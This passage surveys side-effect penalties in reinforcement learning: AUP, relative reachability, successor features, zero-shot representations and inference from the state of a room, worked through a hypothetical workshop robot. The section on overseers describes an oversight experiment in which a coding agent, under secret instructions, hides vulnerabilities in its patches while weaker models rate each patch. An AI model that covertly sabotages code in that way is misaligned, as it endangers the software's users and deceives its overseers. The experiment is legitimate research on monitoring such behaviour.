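The agent did worst on the level with more green cells, where it earned less reward than PPO and needed about 780 steps per episode, compared with PPO's 472. An agent trained with a cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP on that level and on the red-pattern level, but always earned less reward. It failed when new cells appeared at random, usually earning no reward. Wainwright and Eckersley, who built the suite, had noted in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that such penalties also give an agent a reason to destroy newly generated patterns, because doing so brings the grid closer to its starting state.

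Some caution is in order because the agents were tested on the same eight levels they trained on, and side effects tended to rise when the group trained agents on more levels. But the worst AUP setting still caused fewer side effects than PPO for every number of levels the group tried.

According to his blog post, Turner had reasoned before the SafeLife experiments that if AUP works by roughly preserving access to states, a world with a billion states should need a great many auxiliary goals. One was enough, and he took this as strong evidence that AUP is not really about reachability. The inference is weaker than it looks, because that goal had a pattern, unlike independent random rewards for each state. It came from an autoencoder, whose output follows the most useful variation in what a wandering agent sees. When the group replaced the autoencoder with a random weighting of the pixels,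 side effects fell by 48% on the level with random new cells but hardly at all on the other tasks.

In the gridworlds, agents with more auxiliary goals caused fewer side effects, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight did poorly, and the researchers could not explain why.

The goal distribution in SafeLife is thus whatever the encoder learned, and nobody has described that in words. In the workshop, an encoder that had to summarise camera images in one number would probably use it to describe the floor, where ten tiles can change, rather than a small key. Under *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner's LessWrong post announcing the paper, a commenter likewise worried that if the autoencoder misses a detail, the penalty does too, even if the detail is one person's death in a world full of people. Turner agreed that small changes are harder to detect, but thought distance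 would be a bigger problem, since an effect a mile away may not change any auxiliary value.

There is a part of AUP that works for any goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli proved that if the agent can always get from one state to another and back within $k$ steps each way, no goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ in value between them by more than

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

The largest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the difference is at most a fraction $1-\gamma^k$ of it, where $k$ is the number of steps in the return trip. With γ at 0.996 and a return trip of five steps, that is about 2%. A designer can therefore choose almost any goals and still get a small penalty on changes the agent can quickly undo. The choice starts to matter when the agent can't undo the change, as on both workshop routes.

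### Scoring AUP on goals it has not seen

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, whose theorems on delayed goals appeared earlier, also tested AUP on goals the agent had never seen. They let the agent act for ten steps, then revealed a goal. They scored the agent by adding the reward from those ten steps to the most it could earn from there on. In Options and Damage, they compared an AUP agent with 20 random auxiliary goals to an agent that only pursued its task. At their discount factor of 0.996, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 250.

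For the first test they drew 1,000 goals uniformly at random, as they had the auxiliary goals. In Options the AUP agent did better on 78% of them, by 15.6 points on average. In Damage it did better on only 49%, with an average gain of 1.2 points and a median gain of almost exactly zero. The group did not know why the two worlds differed. One possible reason, which the n/(n+1) calculation suggests but they did not test, is that the person's disappearance hardly affects most random goals if the agent still has many states left.

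Another test used the designers' intended goal, which rewards the agent for being at the target and penalizes the side effect. AUP won by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. The group said AUP was designed to pass these cases.

The adverse test reversed the sign of that goal, so that the designer wants the side effect. AUP lost by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage. An agent that has left the crate alone can still wedge it in the corner when it learns that the designer wants this, and it loses only the reward from the first ten steps, whereas an agent that wedged the crate first can't take it out again. This is good evidence for keeping options open when a goal may turn out to be the opposite of what the designer expected. The test would not reveal the workshop's problem, though, because the workshop robot has to choose between the key and the tiles, while in these worlds protecting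 one thing never meant destroying something else.

The scores also measure what the agent, not a bystander, could achieve after hearing the goal. In the LessWrong comments, a reader said that preserving the ability to pursue random goals doesn't necessarily preserve other agents' ability to pursue theirs. Turner replied, "Yup, that's very much true," but hoped that an agent that preserved its own options would also preserve other people's if it then let them use it freely. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same distinction, contrasting methods that protect an agent's own options with a constraint defined by harm to the recipient.

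### Overseers in place of goals

Turner and colleagues expected that a designer would eventually choose the auxiliary goals. They imagined training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to use factory equipment, and keeping the learned value functions as auxiliary goals for a bigger job. The penalty would then respond to anything that affected vases, mess or machinery. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a related penalty whose proofs require only that the auxiliary functions be varied enough. One example function equals 1 while people can still reach the off-switch.

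Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, go further and drop value functions altogether. Any function that gives an action a number can serve, including a smaller language model asked for a rating. They call these functions overseers. With overseer scores $q_i$ and a cautious default action $a_0$, the penalty is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

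and the agent picks the action with the highest $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. There is no scaling term, because the method adjusts λ as it goes:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss observed after the action, between 0 and 1, α is the loss rate the designer will accept, and η is a step size. λ rises after a harmful action and gradually falls after safe ones. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss settles at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default action never causes a loss and that every other action has a penalty above zero.

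In one coding experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. Half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each rated every patch after seeing four random files from the project. Without a penalty, 55% of the chosen patches carried a vulnerability and 29.0% passed the project's tests. With a penalty set to a 5% target for vulnerabilities, 5.0% carried one and 14.3% passed. Always choosing the least thorough patch gave a 12.0% pass rate and no vulnerabilities, so using the overseers' ratings at the 5% target raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points over that baseline.

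Overman and Bayati used more specific overseers in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which researchers have labelled unethical choices. They gave each of five copies of the weaker model one concern: harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust. In one game, a target of 10% reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49.

They also compared their method with a fixed λ in a gridworld where eight species multiply in summer and thin out in winter. Both agents used value functions for avoiding harm to each species. The agent that adjusted λ earned 70 points and the fixed-λ agent earned 62, at nearly equal rates of harm (22.9% and 22.5%), because the adjusting agent could move more freely in winter.

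In all these experiments, the list of overseers serves as the goal set. Somebody chose the five ethical concerns or the eight species, and each overseer's weight depends on the range of its scores and on how many others rate the same thing. The overseers need not be random, and each can judge an action from the point of view of the people it affects, which AUP's own value functions cannot do. The information about what matters is now in the overseers' instructions and in the loss $\ell_t$, which requires somebody to recognise harm when it happens.

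Adjusting λ does not correct a bad list. Suppose four overseers of the workshop rate different aspects of the floor and one rates the tools, and each score changes by 1 when the robot damages the thing it covers. Route A has a penalty of 1 and route B a penalty of 4, so the robot takes route A and loses the key. The loss raises λ until the robot prefers not to cross, and λ then drifts down until the robot crosses again, still by route A. If someone replaces the key after each loss and α is 0.05, the robot crosses on about one day in twenty and loses the key each time, which matches the designer's target loss rate. With two overseers on the tools and one on the floor, the robot would take route B whenever λ is above zero and would not lose the key.

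According to Overman and Bayati, a λ of $B/\kappa$ is enough to rule out harm if every harmful action changes the total score by at least κ and no action gains the agent more than $B$ over the default. When the overseers are random reward functions, losing the key changes the average by 0.0005, so λ would have to be about 2,050 times the gain from crossing. With λ that large, the robot would refuse almost any action that narrowed its options.

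They also warn that their method controls a long-run rate and does not suit extremely rare catastrophes. Late feedback weakens the guarantee only slightly, and less so as rounds accumulate. But the workshop has only one key. If the robot drops it down the drain and the bystander comes in a month later, there may be no later rounds over which to average the loss.

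## Computing losses over many goals, and how approximation changes the distribution

The workshop penalties take only a few lines of arithmetic to work out because the room's 2,048 states follow a simple pattern, but a general method can't rely on one. Relative reachability needs the value of every state for every indicator goal, which for the workshop means a table of 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million numbers. With twenty tiles instead of ten, the table would have about 4.4 trillion. When Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, they objected that the work of estimating every reachability function grows with the square of the number of states.

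In a larger environment, a designer has to estimate losses from a sample of goals, or from a learned function that covers many goals at once. Both methods change which goals the penalty protects.

### One network for many goals

A goal-conditioned value function takes a state and a goal as input and estimates the state's value for that goal. Schaul and colleagues introduced neural networks of this kind in 2015 and called them universal value function approximators. A shared network can learn that a locked door is an obstacle and apply this to goals it has never trained on, whereas separate value functions would each have to learn it.

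Krakovna and colleagues used such a network to estimate the future-task bonus. One subnetwork turns the current state into a list of five numbers, and another does the same for the goal state. The network takes the dot product of the two lists, multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and then applies a function that maps the total to an estimate between 0 and 1.

When the agent moves from state $x$ to state $y$, training pushes the network's estimate for $x$ towards γ times the best estimate available from $y$, since every goal is one step further from $x$ than from $y$ along the best path. Each step updates the estimates for ten goals, which the agent draws from a store of 100 visited states. When the agent visits a state not in the store, that state replaces a randomly chosen stored one with probability 0.01.

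The table compares this version with the exact bonus. Both use the baseline that removes the incentive to interfere. The figures are the number of interferences (Sushi) or side effects (the other worlds) per episode, and the learned bonus's figures are averages over 50 runs.

| World | No bonus | Exact bonus | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
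| Soko-coin, two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Soko-coin, three boxes | 3 | out of memory | 1.04 |

In the four worlds with side effects, the learned bonus prevented most of the damage, and it took about 0.2 seconds per episode on the Soko-coin puzzles. In Sushi, the agent never interfered without a bonus, but it interfered in about one episode in twenty with the learned bonus. When the baseline was removed, the agent took the sushi in about 64% of episodes with the learned bonus and in every episode with the exact one. Rough estimates apparently weakened the harmful incentive to interfere as well as the useful incentive to avoid side effects.

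These results do not show how much of the gap comes from sampling goals, because the learned agents also had a smaller discount factor (0.95 instead of 0.99), fewer training episodes in Soko-coin, and a looser rule for choosing β, which required only 90% of the full task reward. The discount factor alone changes the weights considerably, since a goal twenty steps away keeps 82% of its value at 0.99 and 36% at 0.95.

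### Weight on the states the agent has visited

The exact bonus gives every state the same weight, but the network trains only on goals from the store. In a gridworld with fewer than 100 states, the store can hold every state the agent encounters, so the goal distribution gives equal weight to each visited state. In a larger environment, a state's weight also depends on how often the agent visits it.

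A rough calculation shows by how much. Let $f_x$ be the share of steps that the agent spends in state $x$, and let $u$ be the share of steps that land on a state outside the store. State $x$ enters the store at a rate of $0.01 f_x$ per step while it is absent, and other states push it out at a rate of $0.01u/100$ while it is present. These balance when $x$ is in the store for a fraction

$$q_x = \frac{100 f_x}{u + 100 f_x}$$

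of the time. If most steps land outside the store, a state that the agent visits once in a million steps is in it about 0.01% of the time. Under equal sampling from the 2,048 workshop states, the figure would be 4.9%. (This formula and the workshop figures that follow are illustrations and do not come from the paper.)

The workshop robot's choice of route then depends on what it practised in training. If it has only practised crossing the room and has never turned a tile, its store contains two goals, the starting pattern with the key and the starting pattern without it. Route A makes one of these goals impossible. Route B makes neither impossible if the glue sets around the starting pattern, so the robot takes route B and protects the key.

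Suppose a robot practises by picking one of eleven actions at each step with equal probability, either turning one of the ten tiles or dropping the key down the drain. Somebody resets the room every 100 steps. Once dropped, the key stays gone until the reset, so it is available on only about 11% of the robot's steps. About a tenth of the stored goals therefore need the key, and route A's penalty falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, while route B's stays close to 1. This robot gives up the key more readily than one that weights all states equally, though the two differ only in their training and neither has learned anything about the bystander.

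Krakovna and colleagues' agents started by acting entirely at random and gradually stopped exploring. A workshop robot trained this way would begin with a store like the random robot's, which over time would become more like the practised robot's.

Goals that only a bystander can achieve are harder to cover. If the robot's gripper can't turn a key, only a person can open the cupboard, and "cupboard open" enters the store only if the robot is in the room when that happens. Adding that state to the store by hand would not help, because the robot can't open the cupboard whether or not the key is lost. Its value for that goal is 0 in both cases, so the penalty includes no loss for it. The exact method has the same problem, and a designer who corrects it by using the bystander's abilities still needs goals drawn from what bystanders do.

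Drawing more goals reduces random error but doesn't correct the distribution they are drawn from. Ten draws miss a goal with a weight of 1% about 90% of the time, although the average over many updates is still correct. A goal that never enters the store can't be drawn, however many draws are made.

The network's own errors matter too, because a penalty subtracts one estimate from another. If the estimates for two states have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, a penalty on all change averages about 0.056 per goal even when the two states are equally good. Averaging over more goals does not remove this error, because absolute values do not cancel. The penalty for losing the key is 0.5 under equal weights on states, well above this error, but only 0.0005 under independent random rewards, about a hundredth of it.

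### Successor features

A goal-conditioned network has to learn how each goal affects the value. Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid this by separating what a policy does from what a goal rewards. The designer describes each state by a few numbers called features, $\varphi_1(s)$ to $\varphi_d(s)$, and assumes that each goal's reward is a weighted sum of them:

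$$r(s) = \sum_k w_k\,\varphi_k(s)$$

The value of following policy π from state $s$ is the expected discounted total of these rewards. The weights don't depend on time or on what happens, so they can move outside the expectation:

$$V^\pi_w(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_k w_k\,\varphi_k(s_t)\Big] = \sum_k w_k\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \varphi_k(s_t)\Big]}_{\psi^\pi_k(s)}$$

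The successor features $\psi^\pi_k(s)$ are the discounted amounts of each feature that the policy will collect. An agent can learn them the same way as ordinary values, since $\psi^\pi(s)$ equals $\varphi(s)$ plus γ times the expected successor features of the next state. Evaluating the policy for a new goal then takes one weighted sum. If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the successor features are the discounted number of visits to each state. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that this is the older "successor representation".

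A side-effect penalty needs the value of the best policy for each goal, not of one fixed policy. The agent can store several policies and take the highest value among them:

$$V^*_w(s) \;\ge\; \max_i \sum_k w_k\,\psi^{\pi_i}_k(s)$$

The right-hand side can only be too low, because no stored policy can beat the best possible one.

In the workshop, one feature is 1 while the cupboard is open, and another is 1 while the tiles show a finished mosaic. The first stored policy fetches the key and opens the cupboard after two steps. The cupboard stays open, so with γ at 0.9 the policy collects 0.9²/(1 − 0.9), or 8.1, of the cupboard feature and none of the mosaic feature. The second policy finishes the mosaic after five steps and collects 5.9 of the mosaic feature. The glue on route B sets before anyone has arranged the tiles. The last two rows of the table are for a bystander who gives each feature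 a weight of one half.

| Goal | Baseline | After route A | After route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard open | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Mosaic finished | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Half of each, best stored policy | 4.05 | 2.95 | 4.05 |
| Half of each, best possible policy | 6.44 | 2.95 | 4.05 |

If the first two goals are equally likely, the average loss is 4.05 on route A and 2.95 on route B, so the robot protects the key. The losses differ because the mosaic takes longer than the cupboard, and the routes would tie if each took two steps.

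The bystander who wants both would open the cupboard first and then finish the mosaic, for a value of 6.44. Neither stored policy does both, so the estimate for the baseline is only 4.05. Route B lowers this bystander's value by 2.39, but the estimated loss is zero. An agent that compared the stored policies again at every step would open the cupboard and then switch to the mosaic, but the estimate made at the start doesn't include the switch. A penalty can therefore miss damage to goals that need a combination of skills, even if each skill has its own policy and the features describe the goal perfectly.

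Other goals can't be expressed as a weighted sum of the features. A photographer might need the cupboard open and the mosaic finished at the same time, with a reward of 1 for both and 0 for either alone. No weights achieve this, because giving 0 for either alone requires a weight of 0 on each feature, which also gives 0 for both together. Successor-feature methods project such a reward, replacing it with the closest weighted sum of features on the training data. If each feature is present half the time in the data, independently of the other, the projection gives each a weight of 1/3. Glue that makes the mosaic impossible then reduces the photographer's true reward from 1 to 0, but the estimated reward only from 2/3 to 1/3.

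The estimated loss leaves out damage to anything that no feature tracks. If the features track only the cupboard and the mosaic, a robot that soaks the first-aid kit gets an estimated loss of zero for every set of weights. One feature per state would make every reward over states expressible, but it would require a table as large as the one the designer was trying to avoid.

### Learning the features from data

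Research on zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to obtain the features automatically. An agent first trains on records of movement through an environment, without rewards. It then receives a reward function and has to produce a good policy with no further training. A side-effect penalty could use the same method to look up values for thousands of goals.

Touati and Ollivier proposed one of the leading methods in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021). It learns a forward vector $F$, which describes where a policy will lead, and a backward vector $B$, which describes how to arrive at a state. Each policy has a code $z$, a list of numbers as long as $B$. Training aims to make

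$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$$

equal to the discounted time that policy $\pi_z$ will spend in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, relative to how common $s'$ is in the data. To find the value for a reward $r$, we multiply this time by the reward and add up over states. Because $F$ doesn't depend on $s'$, the total is

$$F(s,a,z)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\big[r(s')\,B(s')\big]$$

where ρ is the distribution of states in the data. The expectation on the right gives a code for the reward, and the agent uses it as $z$. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the match is exact for every $z$, the resulting policy is optimal for any reward.

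An exact match can require vectors as long as the list of states. With shorter vectors, the method treats some rewards as the same, and training determines which ones. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls forward-backward training "pseudo reward-free" because it has to sample reward codes as it learns. The "one-step" variant in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) takes a prior distribution over codes as an input. In both cases the designer chooses a distribution over codes, but training determines what the codes mean, so nobody can tell from the distribution how much weight the workshop key receives.

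*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) widens the range of goals by adding a second set of features that depends on the code from the first. If the first set locates a target roughly, the second can describe that region in more detail, so the model can represent rewards that no single weighted sum could express. The paper also found that forward-backward models scored higher on movement tasks after training on one dataset than on another, so the data affect which goals a model handles well.

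### What happens when the prior changes

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, argued that a designer should state a prior over tasks and train for the best average performance under it. He showed how to do this for several priors meant to assume as little as possible. One, which he calls white noise, gives every state an independent random reward. A smoother version makes the rewards of neighbouring states similar. A third picks one goal state at random, and a fourth scatters several goals with random weights, which may be negative.

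Ollivier proved that successor features implicitly rely on a white noise prior, since the usual projection is the best choice on average if rewards are white noise. White noise is close to AUP's independent random rewards, except that the rewards are drawn from a bell curve instead of uniformly between 0 and 1. A designer who uses successor features without choosing a prior is therefore making much the same assumption as AUP, under which the lost key hardly counted.

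He also proved that the best policy for a code is the optimal policy for the average of the rewards that share it. In a side-effect penalty, this brings back the problem with tile patterns X and Y, because the glue isn't penalized if both goals get the same code.

Changing the prior greatly changed the best features. For goals at single states, the features only need to distinguish every state from every other. Ollivier then worked out the case with a single feature, an agent that can reach any state and stay there, and γ close to 1. Under white noise, the best feature is zero everywhere except at two states. The agent compares the rewards at those two states and goes to the one with the higher reward. A smoother prior still gives a feature that uses only two states, but favours states that are far apart, because nearby states carry similar information. The workshop is close to this case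 before either accident, since every state is reachable from the start. A penalty built on such a feature would protect only two of the 2,048 states.

This is an extreme case, since real systems use many features, but Ollivier considered the narrowness a general tendency of dense random priors. He suggested mixing different kinds of prior, but wrote that it was unclear how much this would help.

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) reaches what looks like the opposite result, that the best features are the same for white-noise, single-goal and scattered-goal priors. The results differ because Ollivier assumes that the agent stays close to the policy that collected the data. For small departures from that policy, a prior affects the result only through the average product of the rewards at each pair of states, which is the same for all three priors apart from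 a scale factor and a constant. The choice of prior starts to matter when the agent can behave very differently from that policy.

All of these priors depend on the data in another way. Ollivier draws goal states from the training data, because uniformly chosen ones might be irrelevant or unrealistic. He also gives a goal at state $x$ a reward of $1/\rho(x)$, where $\rho(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs. In a penalty, the two cancel:

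$$\sum_x \rho(x)\cdot\frac{1}{\rho(x)}\cdot \text{loss}(x) = \sum_x \text{loss}(x)$$

Here $\text{loss}(x)$ is the fall in value for a goal that gives reward 1 at $x$. Sampling from the data with this scaling therefore gives every state in the data equal weight again, and the workshop's tile patterns again outnumber its key. Krakovna and colleagues' goals all give reward 1, so their weights match how often the agent visits each state. With Ollivier's scaling, a state that makes up one millionth of the data is drawn about once in a million samples and then weighted by a million, so a practical sample would almost always miss it.

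Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) tested different priors in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*. Their agent converts 32 example states and their rewards into a code. They trained it on an equal mix of single goals from the dataset, random weighted sums of the state's variables, and small neural networks with random weights. Across simulated tasks such as steering a four-legged robot through a maze and operating a kitchen, it averaged 57 out of 100, compared with 24 for the forward-backward method and 18 for successor features.

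Frans and colleagues then trained agents on every subset of the three families, with the same training budget. The agent trained on all three had the highest total score, although it saw only a third as many single goals as the agent trained on those alone. But in one environment with a simulated running animal, the mixed agent scored 58 on reaching goals, while a separate method trained only to reach goals scored 100. The forward-backward method also beat the mixed agent at running at a required speed. Frans and colleagues called their prior "somewhat ad hoc" and said it was unclear whether a best general choice exists. A designer who knows something about the tasks can build that knowledge into the prior, for example by including rewards that depend only on position.

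Recorded behaviour can also narrow the prior. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) trains a forward-backward model for a simulated humanoid and rewards its policies for covering the states in a set of unlabelled recordings. This is meant to make the model favour useful behaviour while still handling many tasks. The recordings act as an implicit distribution over goals.

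### Tests on side effects

Of the methods in this section, only the goal-conditioned network of Krakovna and colleagues seems to have a published test on side effects. Penalties that use successor features or forward-backward representations appear to have none. Turner and colleagues knew of the 2015 work on shared value functions but trained a separate network for each auxiliary reward in SafeLife. They attributed the success of a few random goals to the correlation between values, and suggested that this correlation might also explain why a shared network can generalise. If so, a shared network may do badly on a goal like "keep the key", which that correlation misses.

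Zero-shot benchmarks score how well an agent performs a task after someone has specified it. They don't measure how accurately the agent estimates the difference in value between two states. A side-effect penalty needs those differences to be accurate, including for states that are rare in the training data.

*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a good benchmark score is enough. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, a model with dense task codes predicted high reward across most of the room containing the goal, with no sharp peak at the goal. In one episode the robot reached the area, doubled back near the goal and ran out of time. A model with sparse codes, in which most entries are zero, reached the goal. If a penalty spread credit for the goal "key available" over neighbouring states in the same way, it would also credit the state in which the key has just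 gone down the drain, and the loss would look small.

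## Inferring likely goals from the present state and from human data

The goals in a penalty can come from the designer or from what the robot encountered in training. They can also be inferred from the state of a room, because the people who use it have been arranging it to suit themselves. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have been avoiding it, so the robot can infer that it should too, even though it never saw anyone walk past.

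The idea resembles Amodei and colleagues' argument that disturbing a room is bad on average because the room may already reflect what people want. A penalty on all change applies that argument equally to everything in the room. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) instead tried to work out which parts of the room people care about.

### Simulating the past

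In the Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) method, a person named Alice acts in a room for $T$ steps before a robot arrives. The robot sees only the state she left behind, $s_0$, and knows how the room works.

As with successor features, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, $r(s)=\theta^\top f(s)$. The designer picks the features, such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and the robot has to estimate Alice's weights θ.

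The method also needs a model of how Alice acts. Shah and colleagues assume that she is noisily rational, which means that she usually picks the better action, and does so more reliably when more is at stake:

$$\pi_t(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{e^{Q_t(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_t(s,a';\theta)}}$$

Here $Q_t(s,a;\theta)$ is the total reward she can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$. She chooses almost at random between two actions that are about equally good, but nearly always takes the better one when the difference is large.

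For any candidate θ, the robot can now calculate how likely Alice was to leave the room as it is. Many different pasts could have led to $s_0$, so the calculation adds up the probabilities of all of them:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

$s_{-T}$ is the state in which Alice started, and $P$ gives the chance that an action leads from one state to the next.

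The robot then adjusts θ step by step to make $s_0$ more likely. When nothing in the room is random, the direction of each adjustment is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0\mid\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{past}\mid s_0,\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t)-\mathcal{F}(s_{-T})\Big]$$

The sum counts the features that Alice encountered in a past that fits the present room. $\mathcal{F}(s_{-T})$ is the count we would expect from the same starting point if θ were her true reward. Suppose the current θ makes her indifferent to vases. No past that ends with an intact vase includes a broken one, but an indifferent person would often have broken it. The sum minus $\mathcal{F}(s_{-T})$ is negative for the "broken vases" feature, so its weight falls below zero.

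Finally, the robot adds the inferred weights to the weights of the reward it was given:

$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

where λ sets how much the stated task counts. There is no baseline and no sum over goals. The method commits to one best guess about what Alice wants, and the robot pursues it alongside its task. Shah and colleagues also described a version that draws many samples of θ according to their probability given $s_0$, which would supply a goal distribution for a value-difference penalty, but they found it slow and noisy.

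### A vase that should be broken by now

The following arithmetic is illustrative and does not come from the paper. Every morning Alice crosses the room by one of two equally long paths, one of which goes through a vase. Three possibilities are equally likely at first: she loses 3 points if the vase breaks, she loses nothing, or she gains 3 points. If each crossing is a separate choice, the noisily rational model gives a probability of $1/(1+e^c)$ that she walks through the vase, where $c$ is the number of points she loses by breaking it. That is about 5% if she minds, 50% if she is indifferent and 95% if she would like it broken.

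The robot finds the vase unbroken. The table shows what it should believe after different numbers of crossings. The last column gives the average loss from breaking the vase, counting only losses.

| Crossings | Alice minds | Indifferent | Wants it broken | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 64% | 33% | 3% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 96% | 4% | 0% | 2.9 |

After five crossings, an indifferent Alice would have left the vase whole only one time in 32. But a vase in a corner that neither path passes would be whole whatever Alice wanted, so the robot's beliefs would stay as they are in the first row, however many years she had lived there.

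The strength of Alice's preference is harder to infer than its direction. The larger $c$ is, the more likely the vase is to survive, so without a prior the best-fitting value of $c$ would be infinite. Shah and colleagues used a Gaussian prior on the weights, which makes extreme values unlikely. An intact vase can show that Alice minds it being broken, but the estimate of how much she minds, compared with other things, depends partly on the designer's prior.

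### Results in five environments

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds they designed to show its strengths and limits. In most of them, the robot's stated task is to reach a purple door, and the stated reward leaves out something that matters.

- **Vase and carpet:** a vase stands on the direct route.
- **Toy train:** a train also runs round a track, and it breaks if the robot steps on it.
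- **Apples:** the stated reward is zero, but the basket holds two apples and was empty when Alice began.
- **Batteries:** the train stops if it goes ten steps without a new battery, and one of two batteries has been used. In the easy version the stated reward includes keeping the train running. In the hard version it doesn't.
- **Far-away vase:** the vase is on the robot's route but was nowhere near Alice's.

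They compared RLSP with a robot that followed only its stated reward, one that was also penalized for any change in the features, and one that was also penalized using undiscounted relative reachability. In this first test, RLSP was given Alice's starting state.

| Method | Vase and carpet | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward only | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
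| Penalty on changed features | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass if penalty is small | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass if penalty is small | Fail | Pass |
| RLSP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The feature penalty failed the toy train test because the robot immediately broke the train to stop its position from changing. RLSP gave a negative weight to a broken train and no weight to the train's position, which did not help explain the state of the room.

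The hard battery test shows a limit of penalties on lost possibilities. Using a battery is irreversible, so both penalties counted it as damage. RLSP inferred from the running train and the missing battery that Alice wanted the train to run. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, because that would explain the state of the room almost as well. This error did no harm in the test, but it would if the robot found a drawer full of batteries.

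The robot using RLSP walked through the far-away vase because Alice had never had a chance to break it. Shah and colleagues then repeated the tests without telling the robot where Alice had started, treating every starting state as equally likely. The robot now avoided the vase. Alice's shortest route from the purple door would have gone through it, so the intact vase was evidence that she wanted it unbroken. In the first room, the penalty on broken vases shrank, because many of the new starting points gave her no chance to break one. RLSP had also learned a spurious reward for carpets because her route usually crossed them, and this almost disappeared. The robot still collected apples and delivered the battery.

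The number of steps $T$ matters more. If the robot assumes that Alice acted for only a step or two, almost any reward fits what it sees. If it assumes too many steps, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking it. But it learns less about what to do, because two apples in a hundred steps suggest that Alice doesn't much care for apples. Where the inference failed, the robot performed as it did with the stated reward alone.

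### Learning the features and the past

Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand and gave the robot a perfect model of each gridworld. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced much of this with neural networks. One network compresses states into features, another estimates which action a person has just taken, and a third estimates the state before that action. Starting from the observed state, the algorithm uses these networks to simulate up to ten steps backwards, then simulates forwards from the state it reaches. It raises the reward for features that are more common in the backward simulation than in the forward one.

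"Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past" tests its algorithm on simulated bodies that have to move or balance, giving it a few snapshots from a policy trained on the true reward. From a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" running backwards, the algorithm learned a policy that scored 5,730, compared with 13,361 for the original. A much simpler method, which rewarded the agent for resembling the snapshot, scored 12,443. The snapshot included the speed of each joint, so it contained nearly all the information needed to learn to run. Simulating the past helped with an inverted pendulum, which the agent has to keep upright. The full algorithm scored 303 out of 1,000 on this task, and the simpler method scored 6. The full algorithm also learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from one snapshot, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. Each average covers only three training runs,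 and the results varied a lot between them.

The more relevant result for side effects is from the gridworlds, where the new algorithm matched the old one only with the original hand-written features. The squares in front of the doors differ from other squares only in that Alice wants to reach them, so learning to compress states doesn't train a network to treat them as special. Lindner and colleagues considered letting a network learn the reward and the features together, but one state contains too little information for that. The network might reward only $s_0$, which is the single goal used in the old reversibility methods.

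### Whose wishes the state reflects

The workshop is a favorable case for RLSP. Suppose the regular users take the key down every day and kick the tiles over as they walk. The key is still there after hundreds of chances to lose it, and the tiles show no particular pattern. If the features include the key and the tiles, RLSP gives the key a positive weight and the tile patterns almost none. The robot then takes route B without being told that the tiles are trivial. With equal weights, it never took route B at ordinary discount factors.

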